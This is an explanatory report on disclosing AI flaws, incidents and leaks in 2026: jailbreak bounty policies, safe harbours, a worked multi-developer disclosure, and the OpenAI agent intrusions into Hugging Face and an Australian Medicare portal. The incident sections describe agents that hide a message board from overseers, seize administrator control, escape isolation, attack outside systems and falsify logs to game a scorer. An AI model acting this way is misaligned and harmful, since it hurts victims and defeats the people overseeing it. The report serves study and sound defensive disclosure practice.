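Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

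The policies that did mention AI mostly accepted reports of flaws that threatened the company's systems or data. Of the policies that mentioned each type of flaw, all 9 accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, and 9 of 10 accepted reports of model theft. Only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepted reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

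Companies gave several reasons for these exclusions. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, Meta said that some problems "cannot consistently be reproduced", and OpenAI said that such problems cannot be fixed directly. Google's reason makes sense when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but it is a poor reason to exclude the university team's flaw, because a biological weapon would harm people other than the user.

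The exclusions also cover many of the problems that the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, since journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a data leak that a company has quietly fixed.

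That study covers policies only up to August 2025, and some developers have added reporting channels since. The table shows the main options at four developers in 2026.

| Developer | Channel | What it covers | What a researcher should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General bug bounty | Flaws in its code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks go to a separate email address |
| Anthropic | Cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; the researcher can publish after agreeing the timing |
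| Anthropic | Model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Participants need consent to publish, even after a fix |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and other kinds of abuse | Generally excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards | Private, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form | Harmful or unlawful answers | No place to describe the method, and no promise of action |
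| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | Problems with its models | Excluded from its bug bounty |

Reporting channels also change. Anthropic has closed an older reporting programme and now sends people to its bug bounty, so the team should check the company's current policy before sending anything sensitive.

Reports sent to an existing channel may also go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

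### The price of a bounty

OpenAI's Bio Bounty pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, double the earlier reward, according to OpenAI (2026). Applicants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They also found it unclear whether participants in OpenAI's or Anthropic's private programme may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

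The university team should therefore decide what it wants to publish before it signs anything. If it has already found the flaw, it can ask the company for an exception that lets it alert governments and other affected developers, and for a date after which it can describe the flaw in general terms. If the company refuses both, it would be paying for the team's silence as well as for the flaw. The team can still report by email without a reward, though it can be less sure that anyone will read the report.

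Companies have good reason to want some confidentiality, since a working jailbreak for biology could do great harm before they fix it. That doesn't justify banning finders from describing the flaw in general terms once it is fixed. Strict terms may even lead to more public disclosure, because some people who find jailbreaks post them on social media instead of signing a confidentiality agreement.

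### One form for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to save researchers from filling in a different form for every company. Before designing it, they compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The systems' reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers wanted short forms, while the people receiving reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

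FLARE-AI handles this conflict by first asking three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of continuing. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions appear next. The university team, for example, would see questions about malicious use. Only six fields are compulsory, but the team could fill in up to 30.

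Once the team names the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report. The team chooses from these, and FLARE-AI sends all the chosen recipients the same report in a format their software can read. The team can also download the report and send it itself. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke in would not find a store of unfixed flaws.

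Researchers tried early versions of the system by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped to fix confusing terms and missing options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The system can deliver a report to a company, but no one there is required to read it.

### Legal protection for testers

A developer whose terms of service prohibit safety testing could close a tester's account or, in theory, sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Bommasani and colleagues report that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour for independent AI testing. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive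 protection.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published standard terms for AI research in January 2026. It lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper, among the proposals behind the terms. Both are meant to extend the safe harbours of software security explicitly to AI. A company that adopts the terms promises not to sue, grants a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards.

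It is hard to tell which developers offer this much. HackerOne's announcement (2026) named Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the new terms. Anthropic's bug bounty has its own, narrower safe harbour. The company promises not to take legal action, but it alone judges whether someone acted in good faith, and it does not promise to keep the person's account open. The bounty also excludes jailbreaks, so someone testing for them cannot be sure that the promise applies.

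In 2025, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that did not mention it. But a safe harbour may not help with a type of flaw that the rest of the policy excludes. The university team should ask the company in writing whether its work is covered, ideally before testing starts.

A company cannot stop prosecutors from charging a researcher. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department said in 2022 it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that includes testing what a chatbot will write.

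HackerOne's terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a team that tests four developers' models needs permission from all four. One developer might also pass the team's report to another that is less friendly. To limit that risk, GitHub's policy is to share a report's substance with another affected company only after telling the researcher and getting that company's promise not to sue.

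### One flaw in four developers' models

Suppose the university team's wording also works on chatbots from three other companies. The four developers are labelled A, B, C and D, and the dates below are invented.

**Day 0.** The team writes privately to all four developers, telling each only about the flaw in its own product, and proposes to publish after 90 days. This is safer than telling B about A's flaw. Under its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw in its systems without its written permission, but says it will never restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere. If the team had told only A and waited for its fix, the other three would have started on theirs 20 days late.

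**By day 15,** A, B and C have replied, but D has not. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence. The team does the same and asks CERT/CC to contact D.

On day 20, A fixes the flaw and wants to announce it. The team asks A to wait, because an announcement would prompt attackers to try the other three. The delay does little harm to A's customers, since the chatbot runs on A's servers and they have nothing to install. A can help more by privately sharing how it blocked the wording. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement for its members, but the public cannot see how much they use it.

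**Day 60.** B fixes the flaw.

On day 90, C is blocking the wording most of the time and asks for another 30 days. D has still not replied. The team has four main options.

| Option | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including the wording | Strongest pressure on C and D, and other researchers can check the claim | Anyone can use the wording on C's and D's chatbots that day |
| Publish the conclusion and success rates without the wording | The public learns of the danger, and D comes under some pressure | Attackers learn that there is a weakness to look for |
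| Give everyone 30 more days | C may finish its fix | The public stays uninformed, and D learns that silence works |
| Wait until all four have fixed it | The team gives attackers no help | D can delay publication forever, and someone else may find the flaw |

The second option is best for this flaw. It keeps the deadline, and C still gets its 30 days before anyone considers releasing technical details. The team should keep the exact wording private even after that, because small variations may still work.

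The team must also decide whether to name C and D. Naming them would show attackers which chatbots to use, and most of the people at risk from a biological weapon could not protect themselves by switching chatbots. The team should therefore report publicly that two of the four remain vulnerable, and give the names to a government body that can press the companies to fix the flaw.

The answer could be different if the flaw let strangers hijack a customer's AI agent and read her email. She could protect herself by turning the agent off, but only if she knew hers was affected.

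### Deadlines for flaws that nobody can fully fix

Research on software has found that disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner. Disclosure works when a vendor knows how to write a patch but has other priorities. An AI developer may be just as slow because it does not know how to fix the problem, and publicity does not provide a fix.

A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, but it is hard to confirm that the fix worked. If the university team retries its wording 20 times and fails each time, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, even if the attempts are independent.

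Nobody has good public evidence on whether 90 days is the right deadline, because developers do not routinely publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect those figures. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It would then help the researcher publish after a limited delay.

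Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, saying that jailbreaks take long-term work across several fields to solve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be true, because Google may need years to make a model that resists every jailbreak but would only have to deal with the reported one to meet a disclosure deadline.

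Their proposal also reduces the danger of publishing before a fix exists. Harmful answers and full prompts could stay confidential, while researchers could describe their work in general terms after the deadline. If even the general description could help someone cause harm (an "idea hazard"), or the flaw is in an open-weight model, the researcher may have to publish only that a serious flaw exists.

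A developer that cannot fix a flaw can still limit what the model does or who can use it. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US government order and restored it worldwide on July 1. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. If a clearinghouse had sent both sides the same written report, they could at least have discussed the same evidence.

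Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher grade for a jailbreak that has no near-term fix, which is sensible because users and the public remain exposed for longer. A company that rejects a report because it cannot patch the flaw ignores this longer exposure.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in better channels, since both work on finding jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. Their case for deadlines is still persuasive, provided the deadline applies to the warning and not to the prompts. The clearinghouse is a harder problem because it would need a working copy of a jailbreak to grade it, and a collection of unfixed jailbreaks for every leading model would be very valuable to an attacker. FLARE-AI avoids that risk by storing nothing, but it cannot check whether a report is true.

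## Disclosing an incident: first notice, deadlines and the full account

Someone who reports a flaw can usually negotiate with the developer over when to publish, because nobody has suffered harm yet. After an incident, an intruder may still hold a victim's passwords, so the victim needs a warning before anyone fully understands what happened.

OpenAI had to give many such warnings in 2026, and it gave some much faster than others. In June, one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal that holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. In July, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took at least four weeks to warn the Australian government.

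### The steps after an incident

A developer should contain the agents, tell the victims and the authorities, and then tell the public what it knows and what it doesn't. After that it should commission an investigation, publish the results and correct anything it got wrong.

OpenAI had chances to contain its agents before they reached Hugging Face. The agents shared Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for them to install. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on June 27 led its responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, preserved its data and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but cyber tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and on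 July 11 they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

Victims need to hear about a breach early, even if the facts are incomplete. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12 but did not report it until September 10. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had since learned to share partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's message.

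That message was informative, but OpenAI sent it to the wrong place. OpenAI explained what the agent had done, listed the kinds of files the agent had read, and said there was no evidence that it had accessed patient records. It emailed the message at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. The prime minister's office and the country's senior cybersecurity officials did not hear for nine days. A developer that has broken into a government system should phone someone senior at the agency and also contact the national cyber authority.

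The first public notice should help people protect themselves, and an organization can publish one before it knows who attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, is a good example. The company said an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had closed the way in and reported the attack to law enforcement. It said it did not yet know whether the intruder had affected customers' data or which AI model was responsible. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

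### What the law requires, and by when

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same as in California | A "serious incident", including a serious cybersecurity breach |
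| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
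| Does the report become public? | No, it is exempt from public-records law | No, it is exempt from public-records law | The Code does not require publication |

The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that takes months to notice a breach can still report it on time. In Europe, the developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. From 2027, California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year.

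California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers stealing or tampering with model weights, or losing control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

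None of the three sets of incident rules requires the developer to tell the victim. Privacy laws may require this if an agent takes personal data, but not if it takes only an agency's program files and statistics.

### When the victims and the public found out

The table shows three cases from 2026 in which AI agents reached real systems or people. The third is the UK AI Security Institute's July cyber test.

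| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | June 19, Australian time | From July 25 |
| When the organisation running the agents knew | July 20 | By August 12 | July 28 |
| When it told the victims | July 20, 9 days after the intrusion began | September 10, 83 days after the breach | Before it published |
| When the public first heard, and from whom | July 16, from Hugging Face | Late September, from the prime minister | August, from AISI |
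| Delay before the public heard | 5 days | Over three months | At least a week |

Other accounts of the Medicare breach, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date it to June 18. Both dates are correct, because it was still June 18 in UTC. Counting from June 18 to September 10 gives 84 days, but that count mixes two time zones.

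Three more developers acknowledged incidents that summer and autumn. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations since April during misconfigured tests. Meta disclosed a case on August 5, and Google confirmed one in September after the press had reported it.

In three of these six cases, the public first heard from someone other than the organisation that ran the agents: a victim, a government and the press. Six cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they leave out incidents known only to the developer and the victim. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It found the Medicare breach while reviewing past tests and training. It was extending that review back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

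### Which cases would have met the deadlines

Comparing OpenAI's speed with all three deadlines is useful, even though New York's does not apply until January 2027 and the EU's and California's may not cover every case. For Hugging Face, the result depends on when OpenAI should have recognised that it had an incident.

| Date from which to count | RAISE Act, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | SB 53, 15 days | When OpenAI told the victim |
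|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5: responders find that agents control Artifactory | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 | July 20 |
| August 12: OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach | August 15 | August 17 | August 27 | September 10 |

OpenAI was faster than any of the deadlines required if the clock started on July 20, but it would have missed the two shorter ones if the clock started on July 5. A report by July 8 or 10 would have reached an authority before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the authority could have asked why cyber tests had restarted. But OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because on July 5 the known damage was inside the company and the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the agents' messages meant.

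SB 53 might cover the Hugging Face attack because agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. ExploitGym tests hacking skill and was not designed to provoke that kind of deception. OpenAI could still dispute whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It may have filed a confidential report anyway, and the public would not necessarily know.

Disclosure of the Medicare breach would have missed all three deadlines if they had applied. The breach probably falls outside SB 53, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but that report would have gone to the EU rather than the Australian government.

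A deadline also could not have prevented most of the Medicare delay. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the other 29 passed afterwards. If OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of August 12, the Australian government would still have waited 57 days. To give notice sooner than that, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents well enough to spot the breach in June.

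### What METR and Redwood found

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of three investigators over three visits to OpenAI. OpenAI agreed that the investigators would answer seven questions, including what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions.

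On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR said in a draft that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, some of them already in the first set. By the end, METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.

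Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents that received these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through Artifactory. About 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all small and easy to spot.

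The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In its first public notice, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI could prevent a repeat by storing the answers more securely if the agents were only after answers, but removing the impossible tasks and monitoring agents' reasoning would do more if they were trying to deceive a scorer.

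OpenAI's report covers important matters that METR had agreed not to investigate, such as how the company responded and what it plans to fix. It also describes missed warnings, such as when agents reached the internet in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them, but METR did not check that part of the account, so readers must rely mainly on the company for evidence about its own management.

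METR acknowledges that its findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that it relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says the analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

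The evidence may also be incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for the week it studied. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator control of the system that held them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages but could not rule it out.

A full investigation would also look at how training produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR has said that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation of this kind.

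### Correcting the first account

Early notices will contain mistakes and omissions, so a developer should add dated corrections. OpenAI did this on July 28, when it added to its July 21 notice that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, but that making them silently would be.

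The August report changed the account of the incident more than those updates did. The July notice had described a "highly isolated environment" for the tests, but the August report revealed that agents in earlier training had got out to the internet through Artifactory by May 26. Someone who read only the July notice would have thought that the agents had defeated a strong barrier, when OpenAI already had evidence that it was weak.

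The notice also said OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to connect it to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence of events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

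### What governments have done since

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the Medicare breach in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10. The third is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting it does not yet create a duty to report. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets neither a reporting rule nor a start date.

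The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or refusing independent checks of their models. It is considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Legislation could follow in 2027.

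OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment in Australia. Federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The Australian government has withheld the review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. A list of weaknesses in government websites would help attackers. But the public did not learn how slowly the warning had moved through the government until November 23, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

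In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack did not prompt it. The FTC can compel companies to hand over records, whereas METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to share. Those records could help explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the warnings in June and July, but FTC investigations are usually confidential and can end without a public report.

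Australia has not yet decided how long companies will have to report an incident. HeadTopics says that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This would give a developer a reason to report before it has all the facts, which OpenAI failed to do in August. The protection should cover errors in an early report, but not the conduct that caused the breach. Otherwise, a company could avoid responsibility for a badly run test by reporting it quickly.

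## Handling a leak

When information leaks, the organisation that holds it has not decided to release it and may first hear of the leak from a journalist. In Australia, by contrast, a minister decided to release the emails about the Medicare breach.

### Four kinds of leak

People use the word "leak" when documents, a product's code or a model's weights get out. Some also call it a leak when outsiders use a restricted model without permission, even if they never obtain a copy.

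| What gets out | What the public learns | What an attacker gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company believed or planned when it wrote them | Usually little, unless they describe a method or an unfixed weakness | Close the source, but not recall copies |
| Code | How a product works and which features may come next | Clues to internal systems and to ways around safeguards | Change the product, but not recall copies |
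| Model weights | Little beyond the fact of the theft | The model itself, without the developer's safeguards | Almost nothing |
| Use of a restricted model | That the access controls failed | The model's capabilities, until the developer notices | Cut off access |

Stolen weights are the most dangerous of the four. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can run a model themselves. He was describing models whose developers publish the weights, but the same would be true for a thief with a stolen copy.

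Leading developers may be unable to prevent such a theft. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but not espionage by the most capable states. The ratings come from two unnamed people. The public might never hear of a theft, because California's reporting rule is narrow and the reports are confidential.

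Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. Two weeks later, on April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model without permission since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they had guessed where to find it. They were reportedly not using it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

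### How the Claude Mythos draft got out

The public had learned of Mythos on March 26, before Anthropic was ready to announce it. Anthropic published its website through a content management system, software that stores pages, images and documents. Any file staff uploaded was public unless they marked it private. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished files without logging in. By one account, *How Anthropic's CMS Misconfiguration Leaked the Claude "Mythos" Model*, the draft had been exposed since March 13.

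Accounts differ on who found the files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, writes that two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, located them separately. Quartz says Nolan, a Fortune reporter, found them and asked the researchers to assess them. Either way, both researchers had examined the files before Fortune published anything.

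Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were discarded images and logos, but there were also plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The most important file was a draft blog post announcing Mythos. In it, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it expected to see other models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first.

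Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on the day it published. Anthropic closed public access, and Fortune's two articles then appeared at about 10:25 p.m. US Eastern time. If Fortune had published first, readers could have downloaded everything, including the personal files. Even so, copies of the draft had allegedly appeared online by the next day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

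Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. It confirmed that it was testing a model it called "a step change" and said it was being deliberate about the release. But in the statements Nolan quotes, the company neither confirmed nor denied the claim that mattered most to everyone else, that the model was far ahead of all others at hacking.

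Investors reacted anyway, and the next day shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5%, while those in Okta and Zscaler fell 6%, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. Eleven days later, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among its launch partners. When the shares fell, investors knew about the threat but not that these two firms would be among the first to use the model for defence.

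### How accurate the draft was

Anthropic's official announcement on April 7 offers a rare chance to check a leaked draft. The comparison below also uses a partner's announcement from the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), and test scores from DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

| Subject | Leaked draft | Official account in April | Match |
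|---|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | Anthropic's most powerful model, in a new tier above Opus | Its most advanced model, in a "fundamentally new model class" | Yes |
| Scores | "Dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests including cybersecurity | 83.1% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Cyber skill | Far ahead of any other AI model | Better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Similar, but a different comparison |
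| Cost | Very expensive to run and to use | $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, once free credits run out | Yes |
| Release | Early access first, then gradually wider access | Selected organisations only, with no plan for general release | Partly |
| Name | Mythos in one version, Capybara in another | Claude Mythos Preview | One of the two |

The draft described the model more accurately than it described Anthropic's plans. In the draft, Anthropic promised to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". In April, Anthropic instead made wider use of similar models conditional on better safeguards. Someone who relied on the draft would have expected the public to get this model too soon and attributed too much of the delay to cost.

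This comparison can show that the draft was genuine and fairly current, but not that its claims were true, since Anthropic wrote both texts. In a more independent check, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was better at cyber tasks than earlier available models but could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. This supports the claim that Mythos was ahead, but not necessarily that it was "far ahead".

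The official release also gave readers evidence, whereas in March they had mostly conclusions. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic described specific flaws the model had found and published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling commercially.

### The Claude Code leak

On March 30, four days after Fortune's articles, Anthropic made a second mistake, which exposed far more material but much less about safety. It released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a source map, which is a file that lets people reconstruct the original code. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed the file and posted the code on X. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code had more than 512,000 lines across 1,900 files.

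The leaked code was for the software around the model, which controls how the model uses other tools and sets some limits on its behaviour. Anthropic said the leak included no sensitive customer data or credentials, and the model's weights were not exposed either. The public also gained almost no new information about how dangerous the model was. Competitors could, however, study how the product worked, and readers found signs of unreleased features, including agents that keep working in the background. Paz said in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

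People had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic removed it, and it kept circulating afterward. GitHub initially processed copyright takedown notices against a network of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

### What to do with leaked material

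A journalist or researcher who receives leaked material should first establish that it is real. *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, by an independent writer at iter.ca, does this for the Mythos draft by tracing how the files could have come from Anthropic's website. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported a source's account of unauthorised use of Mythos. A live demonstration is harder to fake than screenshots, but it shows only that someone has access, not what they have done with it.

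An outside expert can help assess a leak when its source has a commercial interest in it. In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and accessed salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications. Both companies had a financial interest in the story, since Cathedral sells AI-based security and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the head of security at another AI company, to review the findings. He said Cathedral had "found something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

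Next, the journalist should tell the developer and allow time to close the exposure. A few hours may be enough for a misconfigured website. The purpose is to protect people and hear the developer's reply, so the journalist should not give the developer a veto over the story. As with a flaw in a model, anyone looking through an exposed system should stop once they can show the problem exists.

The published story should leave out anything that mainly helps an attacker. Fortune could safely report that Anthropic feared the model's hacking skills. If the files had described an unpatched browser flaw, Fortune could have reported that Anthropic had found a flaw without explaining it. A journalist can describe what leaked code shows without linking to a copy, and can leave out how someone gained unauthorised access until the developer has closed that route.

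Reporters should clearly label leaked drafts as drafts. The two versions of the Mythos post used different names, and the Capybara version still had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle. Reporters covering them should say that the name was undecided and specify which claims the company had confirmed. They should also correct their own mistakes. Fortune updated its Claude Code story with further comments from Anthropic and technical clarifications from a source, and added a note saying so.

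Researchers also have to avoid inferring too much from a leak. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI agents, uses press reports of the Claude Code leak as evidence of how large such a product can be. It does not estimate how much of the code AI wrote, because neither press coverage nor user forums can establish that.

### What the developer should do

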